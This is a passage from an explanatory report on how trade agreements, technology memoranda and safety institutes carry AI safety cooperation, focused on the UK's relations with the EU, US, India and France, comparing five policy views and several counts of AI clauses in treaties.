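# Trade agreements and AI safety cooperation, with the UK's relations with the EU, the US, India and France as the main cases

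## What trade agreements, technology memoranda and safety institutes do

A trade agreement is a treaty in which states set tariffs and rules for trade with each other. The best-known kind is the free trade agreement, which removes most tariffs between its parties. A newer kind, the digital economy agreement, covers data flows, software and electronic contracts. Many free trade agreements now have a digital trade chapter on the same subjects. Li and Tanita (2024), in *AI-Related Disciplines*, used a database at the University of Lucerne to count 122 agreements with such a chapter by November 2023.

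A few trade agreements now mention artificial intelligence. Inter Press Service's *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements*, a February 2025 article by three writers from the UN's economic commission for Asia and the Pacific, put the number at 16 worldwide, about 2.5 per cent of all trade agreements. Fourteen of the 16 came from Asia-Pacific economies. Governments have meanwhile signed technology memoranda, issued declarations on AI at summits and set up public bodies to test advanced models. Trade agreements are attractive for AI safety work because a state that breaks one can face penalties, whereas most safety cooperation relies on goodwill. How much the threat of penalties helps depends on what the governments are trying to do together and which instrument they choose.

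### Four tasks

"AI safety cooperation" is a loose phrase. It covers at least four tasks, which demand roughly increasing commitment from the states involved.

Sharing information on risks is the lightest kind of cooperation. One government tells another about an accident, a form of misuse or a dangerous capability that its experts have found. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on advanced AI and to open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents (reported by Berkowitz, 2026, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Each side controls what it discloses.

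Testing models together requires more than sharing information, because someone has to provide access to a model, which usually belongs to a company. Two governments may examine the same system jointly, or run the same tests separately and compare results. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Washington and Beijing expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange is closer to sharing information than to joint testing, because neither side has to give the other access to its models.

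Aligning standards means adopting the same definitions, measurements and technical requirements. Its strongest form is mutual recognition, in which each side accepts the other's product tests or certificates. According to *EU-UK digital cooperation*, a research note for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), the EU and the UK already work on AI standards through the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. A state that aligns its standards gives up some freedom to write its own rules later.

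Restraining development is the most demanding task. Governments would agree that nobody will build certain systems, either at all or until some safety condition is met. Each would give up a commercial and perhaps a military advantage, and would need a way to check that the others had done the same. The current US government publicly rejects the idea. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes President Trump telling Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation." According to Bessent, Trump and President Xi Jinping of China did agree that week that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That agreement limits how armed forces use AI but does not restrict its development.

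The order is only approximate. In *Looking ahead*, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) sorted possible joint work between the British and EU bodies by how closely they should cooperate. They recommended full collaboration on standards, looser coordination on parts of model testing, and simple communication on risk monitoring and incident reports. Standards may rank above testing in this scheme because officials can draft a standard together without seeing any company's secrets.

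### The instruments, in order of legal weight

| Instrument | Who signs | Who approves | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declaration | Leaders or ministers, or nobody where they simply publish a text | The governments themselves | Governments stop acting on it |
| Memorandum of understanding | Ministers or heads of agencies | Normally no parliament | One side gives notice, or the work stops |
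| Best-endeavour clause in a trade agreement | Ministers, or the EU's representatives, as part of the whole treaty | Each party under its own rules for treaties | The parties amend the treaty, or one of them withdraws after formal notice |
| Binding clause with dispute settlement | As for the best-endeavour clause | As for the best-endeavour clause | As for the best-endeavour clause, but a breach in the meantime can bring trade penalties |

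A summit declaration records intentions, and its value depends on the follow-up. In the joint statement of their May 2025 summit, the EU and the UK undertook to carry out their plans "in accordance with our respective procedures and legal frameworks", so they still had to pass any law or agree any treaty that a plan required. The Centre for European Reform's *EU-UK relations* (2026) describes the statement as largely a list of points on which the two sides already agreed, and treats the Common Understanding, a second paper from the same summit, as more operational.

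Governments do not even need to agree on a single text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) compares the two official accounts of the September agreement. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference is in vocabulary. Trump prefers "super intelligence", and four days later he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use it. For now, the new term has the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence" (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026).

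A memorandum of understanding is usually more specific. It names the agencies that will do the work, the subjects and sometimes a timetable, but normally creates no legal duty. According to Inter Press Service, South Korea and Singapore signed one on AI in 2022, and Australia signed one with each of them in 2024, all three adding to existing trade agreements. Regulators can make similar arrangements without their ministers. In May 2024 a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive, signed one with Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, for joint training, expert discussions and studies on online platforms. Because no parliament has to vote on these memoranda, they take effect quickly and a government can drop one without breaking any law. The US–UK technology memorandum of September 2025 is of this kind.

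Many AI clauses in treaties are weaker than they look because they are best-endeavour clauses, under which the parties promise to try, to cooperate or to recognise something, with no duty to reach a result. One example is in the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) of Chile, New Zealand and Singapore. Li and Tanita call DEPA the first enforceable agreement with a clause solely about AI, but they also find that this clause merely encourages the parties to take international principles into account. "Enforceable" describes the agreement as a whole, and arbitrators would struggle to find that a party had broken a promise to consider something.

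A soft clause does gain some permanence from being in a treaty. The EU–UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement has governed trade between the two since 2021, and either side must give twelve months' notice to terminate it. It has a specialised committee that discusses digital trade, which gives officials a standing meeting at which to raise a subject. Article 776 also required the parties to review the agreement's implementation in 2026.

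Binding clauses create a legal duty, and dispute settlement gives the other party a remedy. The parties usually consult first. If that fails, a panel of arbitrators decides whether a breach occurred. If the losing party does not comply, the winner may withdraw trade benefits of similar value, typically by raising tariffs. Negotiators can also exclude a binding clause from this procedure, in which case a breach is unlawful but does not lead to a loss of trade benefits. Sisto and van der Marel's *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, a paper for the think tank ECIPE, therefore separates binding from non-binding provisions before measuring their effects, and notes that enforceability is uneven across digital rules.

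### Who may sign what

The EU's founding treaties give it exclusive power over trade policy, so France cannot conclude a trade agreement of its own. The Commission negotiates on a mandate from the member governments, and those governments and the European Parliament must approve the result. National parliaments also vote if the agreement covers matters reserved to the member states. If France wanted an AI clause in a trade treaty with the UK, it would have to persuade the rest of the EU. France can still sign treaties on other subjects, sign memoranda on AI and host summits. The Centre for European Reform notes that the UK has made new treaties with both France and Germany since July 2024. The EU also acts as a whole in running its existing treaty with the UK. A British minister and a European Commissioner co-chaired the February 2026 meeting of the treaty's governing council, according to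 the UK government's *Joint statement on the Withdrawal Agreement Joint Committee* (2026).

The UK left the EU in January 2020 and has since negotiated its own trade agreements. Ministers negotiate and sign a treaty, then the government lays it before Parliament for 21 sitting days. The House of Commons can delay ratification by objecting, but it cannot amend the text. Parliament has more control when a treaty requires a change in domestic law. India's executive has even more freedom than the UK's. The cabinet approves trade agreements, and Parliament acts only if a law has to change.

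In the United States, the label "trade deal" covers two different things. One is a full trade agreement, which normally requires both houses of Congress to pass a law approving and implementing it, because the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce. Congress passed such a law for the agreement with Mexico and Canada that replaced NAFTA. Signing an agreement does not guarantee that it will take effect. The United States signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership with eleven other countries, but the first Trump administration withdrew before ratification.

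A president can also make deals on his own authority, within the tariff powers that existing statutes give him. Such deals can be made quickly, but the president who signed one, or a successor, can abandon it about as quickly. The book chapter *Thinking about the future design of preferential trade agreements* does not count Trump's first-term trade deal with China as an ordinary trade agreement. The two countries' 2026 arrangements also came out of leaders' meetings. They include a Board of Trade, a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and a truce that runs to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

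### The bodies that test and regulate models

Most of the practical work falls to specialised public bodies. Three matter here, and only one of them has legal powers over companies.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the British government's technology department. It tests frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and researches how to make such models safer. Developers give it access by agreement, and no statute requires them to submit a model. The UK has no general AI law. A private member's bill of March 2025 would have created a central AI authority, but Niestadt reports that it had made no significant progress a year later.

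The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to match the president's vocabulary. It too depends on companies' consent. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and the government gains no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In the White House Accord, signed in September 2026, six technology companies made voluntary promises of internal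 controls and outside audits (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

CAISI's legal status and senior staffing are unsettled. In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by the news site The Information. A foreign partner that signs an arrangement with the centre has to allow for further changes of this kind.

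The EU AI Office is a regulator within the European Commission. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the Commission, working through the Office, can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model. It can also order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market, and can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

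These differences limit what any agreement between governments can achieve. Even if the UK and the US promised each other joint testing in a binding treaty, both institutes would still need the companies' permission until one of the two countries changed its domestic law. The UK and the EU face a different difficulty. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that AISI handles companies' proprietary information while the AI Office is a regulator. A developer may well hesitate to show AISI a weakness in an unreleased model if AISI could pass the finding to the AI Office, which can fine the developer.

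### Dates

- 17 October 2019: China and Mauritius sign a free trade agreement, the first to mention AI; the WTO's *China - Mauritius* database entry gives 1 January 2021 for its entry into force.
- June 2020: Chile, New Zealand and Singapore sign DEPA, with an article on AI alone.
- August 2020: Australia and Singapore sign a digital economy agreement that encourages them to exchange information on AI.
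- February 2022: The UK signs a digital economy agreement with Singapore and a free trade agreement with New Zealand, both of which cover AI.
- November 2023: The UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- February 2025: The UK declines to sign the declaration of the Paris AI Action Summit.
- 19 May 2025: The EU and the UK hold their first summit since Brexit, in London.
- July 2025: The UK and India sign a free trade agreement.
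- September 2025: The US and the UK sign a technology memorandum that covers AI.
- June 2026: Trump orders a voluntary pre-release review of frontier models.
- 25 September 2026: The US announces the AI dialogue and incident channel with China.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and six technology companies sign the White House Accord.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen; AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries Bessent's account of the military agreement.
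- 20 November 2026: At a summit in Brussels that also produced The Brussels Times' *EU-UK summit unlocks youth exchange plan and emissions trade breakthrough*, the EU and the UK commit to a Digital Partnership that "could cover" AI safety, in the wording quoted in techUK's *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?*

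## Five views on whether trade deals should carry AI safety work

Writers on trade and AI disagree about whether safety work belongs in trade deals, and five positions recur. The writers seldom answer one another directly, partly because they have different kinds of cooperation in mind.

### Trade agreements as the best vehicle available

The main argument for using trade agreements is that the alternatives are weak. Kushe and Mugdha (2025), in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, review the alternatives and find none that could produce binding rules soon. Governments designed the World Trade Organization (WTO) mainly for trade in goods, and it has a limited mandate over digital services. Its work on e-commerce rules stalled because a single member can block an agreement that a group of others wants. The OECD, UNESCO and the G20 have all published principles for ethical AI, but no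 state has to follow them. Kushe and Mugdha conclude that a global AI treaty is improbable, if not impossible, because the United States bases its approach to AI on the market, the EU on individual rights and China on the state. Two governments that already trade with each other have fewer differences to settle.

Kushe and Mugdha count 18 trade agreements that deal with AI at all, mostly in best-endeavour language, and do not claim that these clauses achieve much. They want future treaties to define terms such as "high-risk AI system" and "training data", with a scheduled review and an annex that a joint committee can amend as the technology changes. Each best-endeavour clause would come with a timetable for making it binding. A standing Committee on AI and Digital Trust would update the annexes, interpret the treaty and carry out joint audits where necessary.

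The joint audits are the boldest part of the plan and would be the hardest to carry out, because a treaty committee, like the safety institutes, could inspect a model only if domestic law or the company allowed it. Other items on the list have little to do with safety. Kushe and Mugdha want binding commitments to give countries with young AI industries access to datasets, benchmarking tools and computing power, because they fear trade agreements could otherwise widen the gap between countries that develop AI and countries that buy it.

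In *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models*, a Brookings Institution paper, Meltzer (2023) proposes that experts and officials first work out a text in a forum such as the G7 or an international standards body. Governments would then turn it into a commitment by writing it into a trade agreement. The texts he suggests include the G7's code of conduct for AI and the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, both of which are voluntary on their own.

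Meltzer proposes extending two duties in WTO law to AI regulation. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. Its agreement on food safety and animal and plant health requires them to base their rules on a risk assessment. He also wants mutual recognition of AI audits.

These duties would give a government with no AI rules a pattern to follow, but a government that wanted to go beyond the international standard, or to act before the evidence on a risk was complete, would have to justify itself to its trading partners. This doesn't much worry Meltzer, who thinks existing trade rules on data flows and source code support AI governance because their exceptions leave governments room to pursue other legitimate aims. IBM and Google's philanthropic arm helped to fund the Brookings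 programme that produced the paper, and IBM and Google both sell AI across borders.

The idea also has political backing in Europe. The European Parliament's *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy*, a resolution of 20 May 2026, invites the Commission to include provisions on regulatory cooperation on AI in all future digital trade chapters and agreements. Members adopted it by 527 votes to 62, with 59 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary. The resolution does not bind the Commission, but the Parliament votes on finished trade agreements, so negotiators have a reason to take notice.

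The members have a fairly modest aim for such provisions. They want regulators on each side to understand how the other side regulates. Their more ambitious aim is "a global minimum floor of protections against the most serious risks", which they would pursue mainly outside trade agreements. The European Parliament named the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental forum), the OECD's AI principles and UNESCO's ethics framework as the places to work on it. Kushe and Mugdha had dismissed principles of this sort as largely aspirational. Beyond that minimum, the Parliament wants a coalition of like-minded countries to move faster towards high safety standards, with regular talks between regulators and joint investment in testing facilities. It also wants the WTO to set up a working group on AI, though only for dialogue and sharing knowledge.

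### Market access in return for safety rules

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose using trade to press states to regulate AI safety. The twelve authors come from universities, research institutes and Microsoft. They fear a race to the bottom, in which one state relaxes its safety rules to help its own companies and others follow. To discourage this, other states would close their markets to products that use AI from a state with lax rules. The proposal leaves out AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes because, the authors argue, private companies develop most advanced systems and military arms control would take longer to agree.

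They call the scheme jurisdictional certification. It would work in seven steps.

1. States with advanced AI industries create domestic AI regulators and help other states to build similar ones.
2. A group of states founds an International AI Organization (IAIO), which draws up minimum safety standards together with the national regulators. Even "just a few major players" could begin, according to Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary of the plan.
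3. Each member state writes the standards into its own law and enforces them against its own companies.
4. The IAIO examines each state and certifies those that pass. It checks whether the law contains the standards and whether the state is able to enforce them.
5. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states.
6. Certified states may also stop exporting AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to uncertified ones.
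7. After some lead time, the IAIO can make these trade bans a condition of certification, so that a state which fails to impose them loses its own certificate.

The seventh and last step addresses a common weakness of international agreements. A state that punishes a violator loses money and goodwill, so each state would rather leave the job to others. Under this step, a state that declined to shut out an uncertified country's products would risk being shut out itself. Trager and colleagues say this reverses the usual problem, because states would have to act together to avoid enforcement.

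The scheme leaves the choice of domestic rules fairly open, but one suggested version has three kinds of licence. A developer would need the first to train and release any model above a set amount of computation. The suggested threshold is 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training, and regulators would be expected to revise it as algorithms improve. Before training began, the developer would tell the regulator about its methods, data and hardware, and the developer or an outside body would assess the risks. The company would need a second licence, which would depend on its security and its record of compliance. Large data centres, such as those with more than 1,000 specialised chips, would need a third. They could not sell computing power to unlicensed companies or projects, and they would have to report any customer that was training a frontier model. A developer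 that avoided the first two licences would therefore struggle to find a data centre that would run its model.

Much of the scheme's appeal comes from precedents in transport. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but leaves penalties to national authorities. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country falls short of the international standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China and the EU have related rules. A government that wants its airlines to reach the largest markets therefore has to meet at least some of the standards. Similarly, ports can turn away or detain ships from states that do not comply with shipping standards.

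Certifying states rather than companies reduces the risk that international inspectors will learn a leading AI company's secrets, which other states would like to have. Under the scheme, domestic regulators inspect the companies, and the IAIO inspects the regulators. A country too small to run a technical regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but it would still have to impose any penalty itself.

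Trager and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. Customs officers can stop a shipment of goods more easily than a piece of software. The IAIO might need to know the latest techniques to write good standards, and the states that have those techniques may refuse to share them. The great powers' interests diverge more in AI than in aviation. If an important market left, other states might follow, and the compulsory trade bans could collapse.

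The import ban would also be extremely broad. One version covers any AI involved in developing a product. A certified country might have to refuse a medical device that contains no AI because an engineer designed it with a model trained in an uncertified country. Customs officers could not tell this from the device, so they would have to rely on supply-chain records.

None of this strictly requires a trade agreement. States could impose the bans through domestic law, and the founders could set up the IAIO without a treaty. A smaller club of aligned countries could, however, use trade agreements to enforce stricter standards among themselves. Existing trade agreements also matter, because a state would have to reconcile an import ban with the market access it has already promised. Whether conditional market access would restrain the leading developers is a separate and difficult question.

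### Open markets and limits on regulation

Companies that sell AI abroad want trade agreements to serve the more traditional purpose of keeping markets open. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an international trade association for technology firms, makes this case for Britain in *UK trade with the US*, its written evidence to a House of Commons committee. CCIA regards the US–UK technology memorandum as useful for encouraging joint projects but incomplete, because it contains no binding rules to align regulations or remove barriers. It wants the two countries to add a digital trade agreement.

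The argument starts from the fact that developers train AI models on data from many countries and run them in very large data centres, which they cannot reproduce in every market. If a government insists on local storage or local computing, a big company may accept the cost to stay in a large market, but a smaller supplier will probably leave, and customers there will lose access to its products. Technical requirements can have the same effect, since a start-up can design a product to meet one international standard but may not be able to afford a different test in each of thirty countries. CCIA argues that common standards also help safety because they lead to more consistent treatment of potential harms.

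It therefore asks for binding clauses on the free movement of data, the location of computers and equal treatment for foreign digital products and services. It wants governments to base AI rules on international standards, accept test results from foreign laboratories on equal terms and avoid duplicate testing. It also wants a source code clause, arguing that companies will invest less if a government can take their designs or pass them to competitors. CCIA says such a clause would not hinder safety testing, because testers can examine a product thoroughly without seeing its code. It also says regulators can ask for an explanation of an automated decision without asking how the programmer wrote the algorithm.

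The US government takes a similar position in its recent trade deals. According to CCIA, several of the Trump administration's Agreements on Reciprocal Trade prohibit governments from demanding source code or algorithms as a condition of market access. They also contain promises on international standards and duplicate testing. In one, Cambodia promised not to introduce a digital competition regime that "unreasonably or unjustifiably restricts U.S. commerce". CCIA suggests that the UK make a comparable promise about how it applies its competition regime, which it describes as a backstop that would reassure American investors without unduly limiting the British competition authority. The effect of such a promise would depend heavily on who decided what counted as unreasonable.

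Some of the industry's requests go beyond equal treatment. In *Delivering on the prosperity deal for digital*, an article on its Disruptive Competition Project blog, CCIA hopes that a US–UK agreement would support "moderating approaches to regulating AI". It wants regulators to base fines on a company's domestic turnover, whereas the EU's AI Act ties its maximum fines to worldwide turnover. A British promise to do this would rule out a penalty like the EU's in any future UK law. The article also calls for a "do-no-harm approach" to digital regulation, under which governments would weigh the possible harm to innovation before proposing new rules. It adds that the first precondition for a serious deal is likely to be action on the UK's digital services tax.

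A rule against discrimination would still allow a strict AI law that applied equally to British and American companies, whereas a promise to regulate lightly would discourage any strict law. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice because American companies build most of the frontier models sold in Britain. A neutral safety rule would fall mainly on those companies, and the US government could present it as discrimination.

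### Room to regulate

Critics of digital trade rules object that governments are giving up regulatory powers before they know which ones they will need. Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, apply this argument to source code clauses in British trade agreements. They point out that nobody yet knows what a good audit of a large AI model will involve or how much a developer will have to disclose. They are confident that auditors who see more can test more thoroughly, and that auditors need access to a model's inner workings as well as its answers. A poor audit may do harm if it persuades the public to trust a system that nobody has examined properly. They therefore see a growing tension between AI regulation and treaties that stop governments from demanding source code, and they consider the exceptions in those treaties too narrow.

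Jones and colleagues also doubt that the clauses do much to protect companies. The governments best known for extracting foreign firms' technology have not signed treaties that contain them. A company normally cannot invoke such a clause itself, because only its government can bring a case under the treaty. If somebody misuses its code, it can sue under ordinary copyright and trade secret law, which may well serve it better.

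The eight authors offer the UK two ways forward. They would prefer to drop source code clauses altogether and to strengthen the treaty rules on trade secrets. If the government keeps the clauses, they want it to:

- define "source code" narrowly, and state that the interfaces through which outside programs communicate with a system fall outside the definition;
- define permitted tests by their purpose, so that it does not matter whether a public regulator or a private auditor carries them out;
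- allow disclosure to workers, consumers and researchers as well as to regulators and courts;
- add a broad exception for regulation, like the one that the EU uses to protect its data protection law.

Jones and colleagues also criticise how the UK makes its digital trade policy. Industry representatives used to give regular advice through an official group, since disbanded, while nobody else had a comparable channel. They propose a permanent consultative group with academics, trade unions, consumer bodies, regulators and the AI Safety Institute (now AISI). Negotiators could then get comments on a draft source code clause from AISI staff who test frontier models.

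For a time the US government shared some of these doubts. In October 2023 it withdrew its support for international rules on source code, data flows, server location and non-discrimination, saying it needed room to regulate AI and other digital technologies. According to CCIA, the Trump administration's recent deals have brought source code protection back. The European Parliament sides with the critics here, although it also wants AI cooperation written into trade agreements. Its resolution calls for digital trade agreements to preserve the technical access regulators need to enforce the AI Act, and for independent researchers and civil society to have access to source code and algorithms.

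In *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, Kirkwood (2026) focuses on political bargaining more than treaty wording. She asks whether the British government will trade away digital regulatory powers to complete the technology deal with Washington, when it is unclear what the UK would gain. The main disputes are over the digital services tax, which takes 2 per cent of large platforms' British revenues, and online safety rules. Neither is an AI safety measure, and the UK has no general AI law to give up, so any effect on AI safety would be indirect. Ministers who had conceded on tax and online safety to win a deal might hesitate to introduce an AI law that the US disliked, even if the agreement did not prevent it.

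### A separate technical channel

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution in 2026, would keep safety talks separate from trade and other political disputes. They advise the United States and China not to treat their renewed dialogue on AI as an arms control negotiation. Neither side should expect formal agreements or demand a concession for each one it makes. They think regular contact between qualified experts is a more realistic way to build trust.

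MacCarthy and Schonander list cyberattacks, the misuse of AI in biology or in connection with nuclear weapons, and ordinary unreliability, such as invented facts and defective code, as topics for the experts. Each side could explain how it tests models, assesses and reduces risks, and conducts red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. Neither side would have to sign a binding commitment or change policy at the same time as the other. Export controls, open-source models and Chinese access to advanced American models would stay off the agenda, because a quarrel about any of these could end the talks.

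Two rivals that compete over chips may still both gain from knowing how to stop a model from helping a terrorist. MacCarthy and Schonander want to protect this narrow shared interest by keeping the talks narrow too. If the exchange goes well, they would let it grow into an international network of specialists, modelled on existing networks between government agencies. The network would deal only with technical risk management and stay out of global AI regulation.

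The AI dialogue and incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 are roughly of this kind. They are not fully separate from trade, though, because the same leaders and senior advisers also handle tariffs and chips. Even if the experts keep export controls off their agenda, a president can still cancel the meeting over them.

### Which task each view has in mind

The five positions overlap less than their holders' general statements suggest when compared on the four tasks of sharing information, testing together, aligning standards and restraining development.

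| View | Holders | Main task | Preferred instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best vehicle available | Kushe and Mugdha, Meltzer, European Parliament | Aligning standards, with some sharing of information and, for Kushe and Mugdha, joint audits | AI clauses that grow more binding over time |
| Market access for safety | Trager and colleagues | Aligning minimum standards and, through licences, restraining development | Import and export bans tied to certification |
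| Open markets | CCIA, US government | Aligning standards, in order to cut the cost of trade | Binding clauses that limit what governments can demand |
| Room to regulate | Jones and colleagues, Kirkwood | Testing and regulation by each country's own authorities | Trade agreements with fewer clauses or wider exceptions |
| Separate channel | MacCarthy and Schonander | Sharing information on risks and test methods | Regular expert talks without binding commitments |

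Some of these views are compatible. MacCarthy and Schonander want two rivals to exchange test methods, while Kushe and Mugdha want trading partners to agree on definitions and audits. A government could do both, with different countries. The European Parliament already combines several approaches. It supports international forums for minimum standards, trade agreements for cooperation between regulators, and a closer coalition for higher standards.

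The contrast between "safety" and "open markets" also overstates how far Meltzer and CCIA disagree. Both want AI rules based on international standards, and both favour data-flow and source code clauses with exceptions. Meltzer would also commit governments to positive steps, such as adopting the G7 code and suitable privacy laws, whereas most items on CCIA's list are things governments should not do.

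Jones and colleagues write mainly about audits inside one country. Their argument also applies to joint testing between countries, because a government that cannot get access to a model has nothing to contribute to a joint test. Their objection does not apply to a clause under which two regulators agree to meet and exchange information. A person could therefore accept their whole argument about source code and still support the cooperation clauses that the European Parliament wants.

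Other conflicts don't depend on which task one has in mind. Trager and colleagues would shut products out because of how another country regulates AI, while CCIA wants trade agreements to stop governments from fragmenting the market. These positions would be compatible only if nearly all large markets adopted the same certification standard, so that companies had a single set of rules to satisfy. The certification scheme also conflicts with the separate channel that MacCarthy and Schonander propose. Trager and colleagues would make access to chips depend on a country's safety rules, but MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep subjects such as export controls out of safety talks.

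### The questions in dispute

Five disagreements remain once the tasks are clear. Evidence could settle some of them, at least in part.

- *Do AI clauses change what governments and companies do?* Kushe and Mugdha expect soft wording to harden over time, as long as the treaty sets a timetable and gives a committee the job. Jones and colleagues also assume that treaty wording matters, since a source code clause without effect would be harmless. They are talking about different kinds of clause, though. It is possible that best-endeavour clauses on cooperation change very little while binding clauses on source code hold firm, and in that case trade agreements would restrain regulators without giving them much help.

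- *Do source code clauses stop governments from testing models?* CCIA says that testers do not need the code, and Jones and colleagues say that thorough audits sometimes do. Part of the disagreement is technical and concerns what a tester has to see in order to find a dangerous capability. The rest is legal: how widely a panel of arbitrators would read "source code", and whether the exceptions cover tests before release and tests by private auditors.

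- *Does linking safety to trade make cooperation steadier or more fragile?* Issue linkage, in which progress on one subject depends on progress on another, can work both ways. A state will think twice about leaving a safety arrangement if it would lose export markets as a result, and Trager and colleagues count on this. But a dispute over food standards or taxes can also halt safety work that both sides still want. MacCarthy and Schonander fear that wider disputes will derail the US–China talks in this way. Much depends on which is the more likely source of trouble, the safety work or the rest of the relationship.

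- *Whose leverage, and for what purpose?* Trager and colleagues imagine large markets demanding stricter AI rules from the rest. In Kirkwood's account of the UK's talks with Washington, the larger economy presses the smaller one to loosen its digital rules. The method is similar in both cases, and the result depends on what the stronger party wants. A British official might therefore welcome conditional market access in principle and still oppose any precedent for it, knowing that the United States would be on the other side of the table.

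- *Can any of this pressure reach the developers of frontier AI?* Most of them are American or Chinese companies. A treaty between the UK and India could bind both governments perfectly well and have no effect on a model that a company trains in Texas or Beijing. Import bans might reach such a company if enough of its customers lived in countries that imposed them, and chip controls might if it depended on foreign hardware. The United States has a vast home market and designs the leading chips, so outsiders have less to withhold from its developers than from almost anyone else's.

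## What the AI clauses say, and what clauses of this kind change

### How many agreements mention AI

The number of trade agreements with AI clauses depends on what one counts. The UN's economic commission for Asia and the Pacific (ESCAP) counts 16, including only treaties that name the technology. Of the 14 from Asia and the Pacific, nine have a provision specifically about AI and five mention it within broader promises of cooperation, according to an article by ESCAP staff. In six of the nine, the parties favour internationally aligned rules for AI but do not specify any existing framework. The three exceptions are the UK's agreements with Australia, New Zealand and Singapore. The poorest countries are almost entirely absent, though Cambodia has an AI provision in its agreement with the United Arab Emirates.

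According to the WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025), 2 per cent of regional trade agreements and digital economy agreements had explicit provisions on AI in September 2025, while 38 per cent dealt with data protection, 34 per cent with cross-border data flows, 19 per cent with cybersecurity and 7 per cent with source code.

The WTO's 2 per cent and ESCAP's 2.5 per cent come from different sets of agreements, so the drop does not mean that governments have been deleting AI clauses. ESCAP's numbers imply a base of about 640 agreements. The WTO used TAPED, the University of Lucerne's smaller database of digital trade provisions. Burri and Vasquez Callo-Müller, in *TAPED*, put its coverage at more than 467 agreements in September 2026. Two per cent of that would be nine or ten agreements, so the WTO may have left out some of the passing mentions that ESCAP included.

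Other researchers count rules that matter to AI, whether or not the treaty mentions AI. Khorana and Mahate (2026), in *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space*, scored 16 agreements between 50 countries on five data subjects: privacy, cross-border flows, public access to government data, the location of computers, and domestic data infrastructure. Each agreement receives one to five points per subject, based on the rule's prominence, its place in the treaty and the strength of its wording. They find that the subjects agreements cover have converged faster than the strength of the duties they impose. Rules on data flows and rules against compulsory local storage are binding most often. A few countries write the templates that most others adopt.

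A high score on this index is weak evidence of safety. For example, a ban on requirements to store data locally earns points for being binding, although it takes a power away from governments.

Sisto and van der Marel, who estimate the trade effects of AI provisions in an ECIPE paper, use the broadest definition of an AI provision. They include 22 types, including those on customs duties on electronic transmissions and the protection of trade secrets.

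| Count | What qualifies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ESCAP, January 2025 | Agreements that name AI | 16 agreements, 2.5 per cent |
| Kushe and Mugdha, 2025 | Agreements that deal with AI at all | 18 agreements |
| WTO, September 2025 | Agreements with explicit AI provisions | 2 per cent |
| Khorana and Mahate, 2026 | Agreements with data rules relevant to AI | 16 agreements |
| Sisto and van der Marel, 2025 | Agreements with any of 22 types of provision relevant to AI | 137 agreements, 537 provisions |

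A claim about "AI provisions in trade agreements" may therefore refer to fewer than twenty treaties or to well over a hundred. Most of the provisions in the larger group are rules about data, duties and intellectual property that would exist even without machine learning.

### An AI article, phrase by phrase

Article 8.2 of DEPA, the 2020 agreement between Chile, New Zealand and Singapore, is one of the earliest articles devoted to AI. The later clauses that ESCAP describes share much of its content. The article is short, with five statements in four paragraphs.

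| What the parties declare or promise | What it obliges them to do |
|---|---|
| They "recognise" that the use of AI has become more widespread | Nothing |
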